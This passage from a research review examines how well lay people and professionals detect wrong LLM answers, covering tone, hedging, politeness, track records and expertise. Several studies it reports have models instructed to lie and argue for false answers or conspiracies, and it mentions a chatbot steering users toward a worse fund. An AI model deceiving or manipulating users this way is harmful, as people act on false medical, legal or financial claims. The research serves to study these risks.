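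Stated confidence could help users tell right answers from wrong ones if it matched the model's own confidence. To estimate the effect, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses in which the wording happened to match. In this subset, participants distinguished right from wrong answers better than participants who had read the normal explanations. This was a simulation, though, because no participant had used a model whose wording consistently matched its confidence. People who did might learn to rely on the wording more.

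The matched wording did not improve participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions, because they rarely knew enough to correct the model. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. The models were right on about half of all questions, so participants did tend to reject weaker answers. These figures imply that they rejected roughly 22% of wrong answers and 14% of right ones, which again gives a d′ of about 0.3. A person with a medical or legal question may also lack a better answer, but could consult someone else if they knew that the chatbot was unsure.

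Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons, neither of which they tested, why the models' normal explanations sound more certain than they should. The first is training on human preferences, in which people compare answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind people choose. If people prefer detailed and convincing explanations, the model will learn to write them even when its answer is doubtful. The second is that LLMs write one piece of text at a time. Once a model has stated an answer, it may continue with whatever best fits that answer, which is usually an argument for it.

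### Length

The second experiment also varied length. Each explanation was long, short, or only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34.

Participants were more confident in an answer when it came with a short explanation than with none, and most confident when the explanation was long. However, the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A right answer received a higher confidence rating than a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with no explanation, and the statistical test favored no real difference. Steyvers and colleagues connect this result to older psychology research, which found that longer messages can seem more credible even when they contain no more meaningful information.

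Length may be a slightly better cue to correctness outside an experiment like that of Steyvers and colleagues. They showed answers to the same questions at different lengths, so length had little chance to indicate which answers were right. Manrique and colleagues found that longer answers about Colombian law tended to be more correct, with a correlation of 0.21 across individual answers. This is partly because the scoring method gave credit for each additional correct point, and longer answers had room for more of them. Stronger models also wrote longer answers, so some of the correlation reflects which model wrote the answer.

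Even a correlation of 0.21 would barely help someone decide whether to believe a single answer. It would also shrink if developers trained every model to write long answers because users like them.

### Hedging

Steyvers and colleagues tested only first-person hedges. Chatbots also hedge impersonally, for example by writing that the cause of a symptom is not always clear. Kim and colleagues tested both kinds on medical questions in a 2024 experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review. Impersonal hedges are more ambiguous, because "it's not clear" could mean that nobody knows, whereas "I'm not sure" means that this answer may be wrong. A reader who thinks nobody knows may see no point in asking a doctor.

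Like a confident tone, either kind of hedge can change only response bias if a chatbot adds it to every answer, and many users will probably stop noticing it. To improve sensitivity, a chatbot would have to hedge more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

Hedging only when unsure also depends on how well the model's confidence tracks whether it is right. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the model was still more confident in a wrong answer than in a right one about a quarter of the time. A user who relied completely on the model's hedges would miss its confident mistakes, which might be more convincing if the user had learned that the model usually admitted doubt.

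### Politeness

In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, polite wording made people less trusting of a chatbot. The 196 participants, students at a public university and a US military academy, answered 30 difficult multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history. Some had no help, and the rest had a simulated chatbot, either neutral or polite, that gave 21 right answers and nine wrong ones. Its right and wrong answers were about equally long, and each wrong answer matched one of the options.

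One question was who designed Hearst Castle, a mansion in California. The right answer was Julia Morgan, an American architect. The wrong answer was Giancarlo Fabbroni, an invented Italian immigrant who supposedly worked in secret at night and died penniless before the building was finished. The details make the story vivid, but someone who knew nothing about the castle could not check them from the text.

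The published averages fit the quiz scores only if they are shares of all 30 questions, rather than shares of the right or wrong answers. On that reading, they imply the following:

| Average per participant | Neutral chatbot | Polite chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected, out of 9 | 1.5 (17%) | 3.0 (33%) |
| Right answers rejected, out of 21 | 1.8 (9%) | 2.4 (11%) |
| Approximate d′ | 0.40 | 0.77 |
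| Quiz score | 68% | 69% |

Participants with the polite chatbot were more willing to reject its answers, and they were also better at telling wrong answers from right ones. Politeness therefore seems to have changed both response bias and sensitivity, and the improvement in sensitivity looks larger than the "modest" one the researchers report. The benefit to the quiz score was tiny because the chatbot gave more than twice as many right answers as wrong ones, so participants lost some of what they gained from catching errors by also rejecting good answers. Both groups still did much better than the students without a chatbot, who scored 39%.

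The researchers suggest that the polite wording made participants pay more attention. Those participants found the quiz more mentally demanding, although they didn't report trusting the chatbot significantly less. People may also have looked more closely because a polite chatbot was new to them, in which case the benefit might disappear as they get used to it.

Another possibility is that the polite rewriting made the wrong answers less convincing. The researchers had an LLM add phrases such as "with respect", and it sometimes changed more than the tone. The polite version of the Fabbroni story ended with the remark that his role "warrants polite further inquiry", which is odd in an encyclopedia-style answer and might prompt readers to check it. The polite version of the right answer had no such remark. If other wrong answers changed in similar ways, participants may have noticed strange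 wording rather than become better at judging facts.

### Conversational style

A friendly manner can also make people more trusting. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested this with 477 US adults who believed they were trying out a new health assistant. The assistant gave everyone false information. One claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer, Liao told Penn State's news service (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

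The researchers tested a more conversational and a less conversational version of the assistant. According to Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian news report on the experiment, the more conversational version greeted participants, made small talk and remembered details from earlier in the chat. It also displayed its replies letter by letter, as if it were typing. The other version lacked these features, but both made the same false claims.

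Participants trusted the more conversational assistant more. Liao and Sundar found that its style weakened the belief that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgment. According to Век, it did not make participants think the assistant was more accurate or objective. People may therefore trust a friendly chatbot more without any new reason to think its facts are right. A similar effect may explain why the extroverted financial advisor was popular even though it gave worse advice.

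The experiment can't show whether the style affected sensitivity, because the assistant never gave only correct information. The style was unrelated to accuracy, so a change in response bias is more likely. If so, people would also trust a conversational assistant more when it gave good advice, which would help those who are too suspicious of it. An experiment with both right and wrong advice could test this.

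Liao and Sundar also gave some participants a way to verify the information. A cue that participants couldn't act on made little difference, but those who used the verification feature found the information less credible. When checking was optional, 61 of 122 participants checked. They may already have been more doubtful, but another group had to check, so prior doubt doesn't explain the whole result. Participants only checked false information, so it is unclear whether they would have regained trust after checking a true answer.

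The results for politeness and conversational style may not conflict. Adding "with respect" to an encyclopedia entry makes it more formal and a little strange, while small talk makes a chatbot seem more like a person. The experiments also measured different things. Quiz participants had to choose an answer, while those in the health experiment rated how much they trusted one.

### Persuasive arguments for false claims

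People can also misjudge an answer after considering its arguments carefully, because an LLM can argue persuasively for something false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an LLM about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie.

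The models substantially changed people's beliefs both toward and away from the conspiracy, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants who heard arguments for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and collaborative than those who heard arguments against it did. Earlier research cited in the paper suggests that LLMs persuade people mainly by presenting a lot of relevant evidence. For a lay user, the amount of apparent evidence is another cue that an answer is correct, and a model that isn't limited to true claims can always supply more.

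Participants were still somewhat sensitive to the truth. Arguments against a conspiracy produced large changes in belief more often than arguments for one. They also greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote afterward, while arguments for a conspiracy had little effect on the posts. People may examine a claim more carefully before repeating it in public than when deciding privately whether to believe it. Advice about a person's own health or money usually leads to a private decision, so people may not examine it as carefully.

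Changing the models' instructions helped more reliably. Telling the models to give only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. As in the experiment with the two funds, people's final beliefs depended heavily on what someone had told the chatbot to argue.

### The source and whether the advice seems right

*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) found that people react differently to the same advice depending on who gives it, so style isn't all that matters. In July 2025, 1,502 US adults read conversations in which a fictional patient received advice from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. Some of the advice fitted common expectations and some went against them, but the researchers considered both kinds accurate.

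In one scenario, the patient wanted to lower their cholesterol. The intuitive advice was to eat less saturated fat, and the counterintuitive advice was to eat fewer carbohydrates but keep full-fat dairy. In the other, the patient had chest discomfort. The intuitive advice was to get emergency care, and the counterintuitive advice was to treat acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely.

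| Source or type of advice | Credibility (1–5) | Patient should follow it (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 |
| AI nurse | 3.13 | 3.20 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 |
| Intuitive advice | 3.46 | 3.40 |
| Counterintuitive advice | 3.12 | 3.12 |

Participants found the human nurse's advice more credible than either AI's, so they did not automatically defer to a machine. They did not distinguish significantly between ChatGPT and the AI nurse, even though only the AI nurse had supposedly specialized in medicine. The advice's intuitiveness affected its credibility about as much as its source did, and had nearly twice as much effect as the source on whether participants thought the patient should follow it. All these differences were fairly small, and the average participant thought the patient should follow even the least popular kinds of advice.

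The source affected people differently. People who were more skeptical of medicine, for example because they believed they understood their health better than most doctors, tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent. The correlation was weak (r = 0.18), but these people may also be less likely to check the AI's advice with a doctor.

Landrum and colleagues included no advice they considered wrong, so their experiment measures what people accept rather than whether they detect errors. It does show that people respond to the content of advice as well as its style. Users judge whether advice seems right by what they already believe, so, unlike tone or length, this judgment can help them tell right advice from wrong when their beliefs are accurate. Most people know that chest pain can be an emergency, and participants were especially doubtful of the counterintuitive advice in that scenario.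 Such doubt would also help someone whose chatbot wrongly dismissed a heart attack as acid reflux. It would not have helped the participant with symptoms of a brain hemorrhage whom GPT-4o told to lie down in a dark room, because that advice sounded familiar.

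## Do users learn which advisors to distrust?

Someone who can't judge a single answer might still learn through repeated use that an advisor is often wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* People learned to distrust a bad LLM advisor only if they found out the right answer after each conversation. Without that feedback, an advisor that had been wrong every time was about as persuasive as one that had been right every time.

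### Five conversations with an advisor

Participants first answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. Each question had two options, one of them right. One asked whether a helium balloon moves forward or backward inside a car that accelerates forward (it moves forward). The researchers wanted hard questions, and participants got about half of them right, the score expected from guessing.

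Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor by text message and answered each one again. In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5. The researchers told it to argue for whichever answer they assigned and allowed it to lie. They warned participants that the advisor might not always be correct, but didn't mention its instructions.

In the first four conversations, the advisor built a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, twice or never, depending on the group. In the fifth and last, it always argued against the participant's first answer. The table shows how many participants it persuaded in that last conversation.

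| Experiment | Last question | Feedback after each conversation | Advisor always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Participant sure and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | Participant sure and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |

In Experiment 1, the last question was one that the 123 psychology students had been very unsure about (average confidence 21%). After four wrong answers in a row, the advisor still persuaded 61% to switch answers, while Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. These participants had good reason to keep their first answer, because on a question with two options, a user can learn as much from an advisor that is always wrong as from one that is always right, by picking the opposite.

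Experiment 2 repeated this with 128 students and no feedback, and the advisor's record made no difference. But the two experiments took place at different times, so the students might have differed in some other way. Experiment 3 dealt with this by randomly assigning 420 students to feedback or no feedback. It also made the test harder by ending with the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so everyone who switched gave up a right answer. About half of the students had conversations, and the others received bare hints.

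The advisors' track records again mattered when users got feedback. Without feedback, the advisor that had never been right did slightly better than the one that had always been right (48% against 38%), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

### A good record and the next mistake

Feedback made participants less likely to be misled by the bad advisor, but more likely to be misled by the good one when it was wrong. When the advisor that had been right four times out of four argued for a wrong answer, it persuaded 67% of participants who knew its record and 38% of those who had received no feedback. Trusting it was reasonable, but an advisor's record can't show which of its answers are wrong. In signal detection terms, the record changes a user's response bias toward the advisor but not their sensitivity to its individual errors.

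Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in LLMs starts high and is lost rather than gained. This fits the results on questions people were unsure about, where even an advisor with no record persuaded most of them. But the gap between 67% and 38% suggests that a confirmed good record can also raise trust when people start with a firm answer of their own. An exploratory comparison in Experiment 4 also suggests that a good record can raise trust. GPT-5 persuaded 74% of participants who had no record to judge it by and 90% of those who had seen it be right four times.

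Participants' opinions of an advisor were sometimes more accurate than their decisions about whether to follow it. In Experiment 1, most participants whose advisor had never been right still followed it in the last conversation. Afterward, they rated their likelihood of following its advice in real life at only 2.5 out of 7. In Experiment 2, even without feedback, participants estimated that the bad advisor had been wrong more often than the good one, yet the two were equally persuasive.

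Participants were less able to tell why an advisor was wrong. Those who had received feedback on the bad advisor considered honest mistakes and deliberate deception about equally likely. When a chatbot has a commercial motive, like the one that promoted the worse of two funds, a user who attributes a bad recommendation to an honest mistake may not suspect that the next one will favor the same seller.

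### Sensing that an answer is false

People sometimes noticed falsehoods without help. In the first conversation of Experiments 1 and 2, before the advisor had a track record, it persuaded 84% of the participants it disagreed with when its answer was true and 57% when its answer was false. If we treat not being persuaded as judging the answer false, the hit rate is 43% and the false alarm rate is 16%. This gives a d′ of about 0.8, higher than lay users achieved in most of the experiments on health advice and on LLMs' explanations.

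These first conversations were about questions that participants had answered confidently. The last conversation of Experiment 1 was about the questions they were least sure of, and true answers no longer had an advantage. The advisor persuaded 76% of participants when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that was not significant.

Jones and colleagues pooled data from all four experiments to see how participants' confidence affected whether they changed their answers. Among participants whose first answer was right, the estimated chance of being talked out of it was 82% if they had been 50% confident and 60% if they had been 90% confident. Confidence made much less difference among those whose first answer was wrong (83% and 77%). People who are sure of a right answer often know something they can check the advisor's argument against. Someone who is guessing has no such knowledge,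 so a good argument for the wrong answer persuades them as well as one for the right answer.

Lay users usually ask about things they are unsure of, so they are mostly in the second position. Confidence was also a poor guide to who was right. Answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong 45% of the time, although the researchers had picked questions on which intuition often fails.

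The evidence that people sense falsehood is somewhat uneven. In Experiment 3, among participants who had conversations without feedback, the advisor's first answer was almost as persuasive when false (59%) as when true (65%). The LLMs also revealed some falsehoods by abandoning their assigned answer. Across the experiments, they did this in 8% of conversations when the answer was false, and in only one of 1,467 when it was true. One false answer, about how fast a sourdough starter fills its jar, was so hard to defend that the LLM gave up in more than half of conversations about it. If all conversations in which the LLM gave up are excluded, the overall advantage of true answers falls just short of significance, although the effect of confidence remains. Excluding them may be too strict, since some participants may have made the LLM give up by arguing well.

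Participants did not apply what they noticed in one conversation to the next. In the experiments without feedback, they resisted the bad advisor's false answers more than the good advisor's true ones during the first four conversations, but trusted both advisors equally in the fifth. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer but not to decide that the advisor is unreliable. When a user and an advisor disagree, either could be wrong, and the user can tell which only with outside information.

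### Hints and human advisors

Half of the groups in Experiment 3 received a hint instead of a conversation. The hint was a single message that named one answer as correct and gave no reasons. Overall, hints changed the minds of 17% of participants, compared with 42% for conversations. With feedback, though, hints showed a similar pattern to conversations, persuading 25% of participants after a good record and 6% after a bad one. Participants may therefore have learned that the source tends to be right or wrong, as they might with a weather forecast, rather than building trust through conversation.

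In the conversations, the advisor could also persuade participants. Even after feedback had shown four times that it was wrong, it talked 21% of participants out of a right answer they were sure of. Advisors that flattered the participant in their first message succeeded more often, but the researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause.

Experiment 4 compared human advisors with an LLM, GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4.5. The human advisors were other participants, who argued for assigned answers just as the LLM did. The participants were US adults recruited online, with an average age of 37, and all the decision-makers received feedback.

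Across the five conversations, participants ended up with the LLM's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. The LLM already led in the first conversation. In the last, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of participants if its record was perfect and 55% if it had been right two times out of four. For human advisors the figures were 51% and 45%, so a better record barely helped them.

This doesn't show that people trust a chatbot more than a doctor or a lawyer. The human advisors were amateurs who often had to defend an answer they didn't understand, and they made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which their assigned answer was true. One explained that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". Even if feedback confirmed that such an advisor was right, the explanation would still have made them look ignorant. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long and used far more mathematics,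 and its bad arguments may have been harder to recognize. In the last conversation, human advisors persuaded 65% of participants when arguing for true answers and 33% when arguing for false ones, while GPT-5 persuaded 78% and 63%. The gap between true and false answers was smaller for GPT-5, but this difference was not statistically significant.

### Judging an advisor by agreement

Older research suggested that people can judge advisors without feedback. In Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, advisors quickly acquired reputations, and a good reputation was easier to lose than to gain. As Jones and colleagues describe the task, participants estimated the years of historical events and saw an advisor's estimate with a range around it. An advisor who dated the US Constitution to 1450 was obviously ignorant, and one who gave a range of 900 years was obviously unsure.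 Participants who saw an estimate of 1778 might remember what they half knew and recognize that the advisor was competent.

In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) proposed a more general method for judging advisors, in which people treat agreement with their own answers as a sign of accuracy and give it more weight when they are sure of themselves. In their first experiment, 46 people judged which of two boxes contained more dots, over 500 trials. Four simulated advisors, each with a photograph and a recorded voice, were right either 80% or 60% of the time. The more accurate advisors influenced participants more, even those who were never told the right answers.

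Simple arithmetic shows when this method can work. If there are two options and the user and the advisor make their mistakes independently, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

Agreement rate = user's accuracy × advisor's accuracy + (1 − user's accuracy) × (1 − advisor's accuracy)

| User's own accuracy | Agreement with an advisor who is right 80% of the time | Agreement with one who is right 60% of the time | Difference (percentage points) |
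|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| 71% | 62.6% | 54.2% | 8.4 |
| 59% | 55.4% | 51.8% | 3.6 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |

People who know a subject well can judge advisors by how often they agree with them, but this doesn't work for people who are guessing, because they agree equally often with good and bad advisors. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, let people choose which of two advisors to consult, and the results roughly fit this pattern. Without feedback, participants in a dots task, who were right about 71% of the time, could tell the advisors apart and chose the more accurate one 57% of the time. In a history quiz, where participants were right on 59% of questions and had only 15 trials with each advisor, they chose the more accurate one 45% of the time, which was no clear preference. With feedback, that figure rose to 67%.

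In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants' own accuracy was about 50%. The researchers also removed agreement as a clue by having every advisor agree with the participant in exactly two of the first four conversations. They offer two further reasons their participants did worse than those in the older studies: a choice between two options reveals less about an advisor than a numerical estimate does, and an LLM can explain away an implausible answer.

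Agreement is misleading when the advisor shares the user's mistakes. In a second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung varied accuracy and agreement separately. Participants without feedback rated advisors who agreed with them as more competent, whether or not those advisors were more accurate, although accuracy still had a small effect on their decisions. In the history quiz, people without feedback preferred an advisor who agreed more often, choosing it 63% of the time. A chatbot that accepts a user's mistaken premise could gain trust in the same way. But in *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026) found that when advice matched common prior beliefs, participants' opinion of its quality hardly changed and their demand for it did not increase.

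Even good feedback doesn't lead people to make the best use of advice. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 89 people judged the direction of moving dots with help from seven artificial advisers. Participants spent 54 trials with each adviser and saw the right answer after every trial. They adapted to each adviser's quality, but were much less accurate than they could have been, mainly because they gave their own judgment too much weight. They still did so when the researchers told them how good each adviser was. Jones and colleagues found the opposite error. One likely reason for the difference is that these participants had seen the dots themselves, while the advisers gave only an answer and a confidence rating, and could not argue for their answer.

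### Feedback outside the laboratory

The experiments by Jones and colleagues differ from real advice in several ways, and none covered health, law or money. The first three used psychology students at one US university, who earned nothing extra for being right. Conversations in the first experiment averaged 1.2 minutes. Experiment 4 had no group without feedback, so nobody has tested how people do without feedback when the advisor is GPT-5 or the participants are a broader group of adults. The LLMs also argued for falsehoods because they were instructed to, and unintentional errors might be easier or harder to notice. People with a painful symptom or a court date might think harder than students in an experiment, or might be more eager for an answer.

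The feedback, however, was far better than most users get. It was immediate and always correct, and it covered every answer. Some everyday requests give feedback nearly this good. A spreadsheet formula either works or returns an error, and a wrong phone number reaches the wrong person. Medical, legal and financial advice rarely gives such clear results. Most minor symptoms pass whatever the chatbot recommended, and investment results come late and depend heavily on luck. A tenant who loses a dispute may not know whether the chatbot had the law wrong, the evidence was weak or the landlord had a better lawyer. Jones and colleagues add that some questions, such as those about personal relationships, never get a definite answer.

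Outside the experiments, feedback also depends on whether the user follows the advice. Participants in the experiments learned the right answer either way. But a person who ignores a chatbot's suggestion to see a doctor and then recovers can't tell whether a visit would have found something. Someone who believes a chatbot's claim that they have no legal case will probably never learn from a court that they had one.

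Real advisors also differ much less in accuracy than the ones in these experiments, which were right all, half or none of the time. A person who asks five questions of a chatbot that is right 90% of the time has a 59% chance of seeing no mistakes. To distinguish that chatbot reliably from one that is right 80% of the time, a user would need to find out whether about 200 answers from each were right (assuming the usual 5% significance level and 80% power). Few people ask that many medical questions in a year, and the model may change before they reach 200. For example, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 before Jones and colleagues ran their fourth experiment.

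## How much does expertise help?

Because most users can't judge an advisor by its record, they have to judge its answers using their own knowledge. Three kinds of expertise might help. Knowledge of the field helps people compare the advisor's answer with their own and notice what it leaves out. Knowledge of how AI fails, usually called AI literacy, helps them decide which parts of an answer to doubt. A habit of careful thinking makes them more likely to examine an answer at all.

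Only knowledge of the field lets a user recognize an error directly. AI literacy improves sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong answers from right ones, if it directs suspicion toward the answers most likely to be wrong. A general belief that chatbots make mistakes changes only response bias, which is how readily users doubt any answer. Careful thinking also depends on having relevant information. Someone who thinks about a recommended dose for ten minutes without knowing the normal range still won't know whether the dose is right, unless thinking about it leads them to look up the range.

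In interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), most participants said they could generally tell whether ChatGPT was right, especially on subjects they knew. One participant judged this by whether the wording seemed weird. These reports probably overstate people's ability, because participants could not take into account the errors they had failed to notice.

### Physicians who saw an AI's answer and its sources

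The experiment by Chanda and colleagues shows how field knowledge can help when the errors are an AI's own rather than planted by researchers. Its 46 physicians worked in dermatology in 21 countries. Only three were still in specialist training, and 20 had finished it at least ten years earlier. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system built on the open-weight model Llama-4 Scout that looks up medical texts and cites passages from them. The physicians judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. Nobody told them which answers were right.

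Across 736 decisions, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA's advice. They changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong, and only one of the 46 physicians did worse with CORA than without it. But the published counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of these decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying its answer every time.

The physicians still rejected wrong advice far more often than right advice. Those who started with the right answer kept it against wrong advice in 64.6% of cases (31 of 48), and those who started with a wrong answer switched to CORA's right one in 64.3% (110 of 171). The rough calculation used earlier for the hotel reviews gives a d′ of about 0.7 for the physicians, compared with 0.04 to 0.23 for the lay people who judged the reviews. The tasks were too different to attribute the whole gap to expertise.

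The physicians' decisions depended heavily on what they thought of the sources.

| Physicians' decision | Judged that at least one source supported CORA's answer | Judged that no source supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Kept their right answer when CORA was wrong | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |
| Switched to CORA's right answer when they were wrong | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Approximate d′ | 0.3 | 1.0 |

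When a source seemed to support CORA, physicians rejected much less of its advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. That was often sensible, because CORA was right more often when its sources seemed supportive (92.9% of questions against 65.8%, going by the majority view of three physicians). But it meant they were unlikely to catch a wrong answer that came with a plausible source. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can seem to support an answer without establishing that it is correct.

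The figures for wrong advice rest on only 48 decisions. One group had only 23, so the 95% confidence interval for its 34.8% runs from 17% to 53%. The gap between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its cause is uncertain. The researchers did not assign good and bad sources at random, and physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who was already leaning toward that answer may have rated its sources more highly. Some changes of mind also had little to do with bad advice, since the counts imply that CORA had agreed with the physician's right answer in six of the 23 reversals.

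The physicians' knowledge helped them keep right answers, but in the 44 decisions where their first answer and CORA's answer were both wrong, they never ended with the right one. These were probably the hardest questions, and the physicians were instructed not to consult colleagues or textbooks. Even so, this result matters more for lay users than the physicians' success at keeping right answers, because lay users often start without the right answer.

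### Professionals and planted errors

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of checking it themselves. Researchers can measure it directly by planting errors in the advice, because they then know which advice is wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial by Qazi and colleagues, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations along with conventional resources. For half the physicians, the recommendations for three of the six cases contained deliberate errors.

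The physicians who received only unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received errors in three cases. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second. The harm was large, but if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the second group was still right in about 62% of those cases. Some physicians may never have read the errors, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

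Doctors did worse when they had to check text that was ready to send. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor fixed all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

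The faults included harmful omissions as well as factual errors, and a doctor editing a fluent reply may concentrate on what is already written. Reviewers seem to do better when they have something to compare a draft with. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Someone who took part in the conversation can compare the note with what they remember, but a doctor reading an AI's reply to a patient has to work out independently what it should have included. Omissions may be hard to identify in medical notes too, according to *For the record*.

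### More and less experienced professionals

Within one profession, people with more experience can be much better at noticing when an AI is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

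| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Approximate minimum d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.2 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.8 |

The three groups performed almost identically when the suggestions were right, so a test without wrong suggestions would not have shown the difference. The d′ values are minimums because a radiologist who rejected a wrong suggestion could still choose another wrong rating. Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The system was simulated and probably erred more often than a product in clinical use.

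Other research suggests that experience helps. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found 13 studies that separated correct from incorrect AI advice. Two of the studies it cites found experts less susceptible to wrong advice, and another found the same for more self-confident people.

But experts can also make poor use of correct advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, endoscopists looked for signs of disease in the esophagus with an AI's help. In 16% of cases, they disregarded a correct suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis. When the AI was right, experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis, while non-experts were more likely to correct a mistaken one.

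The way an AI presents its answer can also matter a great deal to experienced professionals. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, to diagnose 20 cases alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. They did not correct the model's errors.

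| GPT-4's advice | Radiologists who gave the same diagnosis when it was right | Radiologists who gave the same diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 75–88% | 63–80% |

When the model gave a single diagnosis, radiologists were good at telling whether it was right, with a d′ of roughly 1.4 to 2.1 depending on whether the model's explanation was also right. They had the scans, so they could check the advice against them. When the model gave a list of diagnoses, their d′ for the first one was between about −0.2 and 0.8, again depending on the explanation.

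GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases, and in three of those the right one appeared further down its list. Doctors had trouble choosing among the suggestions, as did the lay users whom Bean and colleagues tested, so professional training does not remove that difficulty. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, which discourages doctors from thinking of others.

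The step-by-step format's advantage was broadly similar for radiologists with more and less experience, and for generalists and specialists. However, each format contained only four to seven wrong diagnoses, and the model did not make the same mistakes in all three. Some of the difference between formats may therefore reflect how convincing the particular errors were.

### Comparing experts and lay people

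These experiments compare professionals with one another. To measure how much expertise helps, researchers would need to show professionals and lay users the same right and wrong answers and calculate each group's hit rate and false alarm rate. No such experiment on LLM advice in medicine, law or finance has been found, and the closest substitutes each lack something important.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, five physicians and ten lay people rated 90 answers that GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote to 30 questions from a medical forum. The physicians scored qualities such as accuracy and completeness, while the lay people scored ease of understanding, trustworthiness and whether the advice gave clear steps to take. The study therefore doesn't directly compare how well the two groups notice errors.

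| Average rating (1–5) | GPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, rated by physicians | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Completeness, rated by physicians | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Trustworthiness, rated by lay people | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Clear steps to take, rated by lay people | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |

Lay people trusted the three models almost equally, but they noticed that GPT-5 gave clearer steps, and they ranked the models on that question in the same order as physicians ranked them for completeness. They apparently recognized a more thorough answer without concluding that the others deserved less trust.

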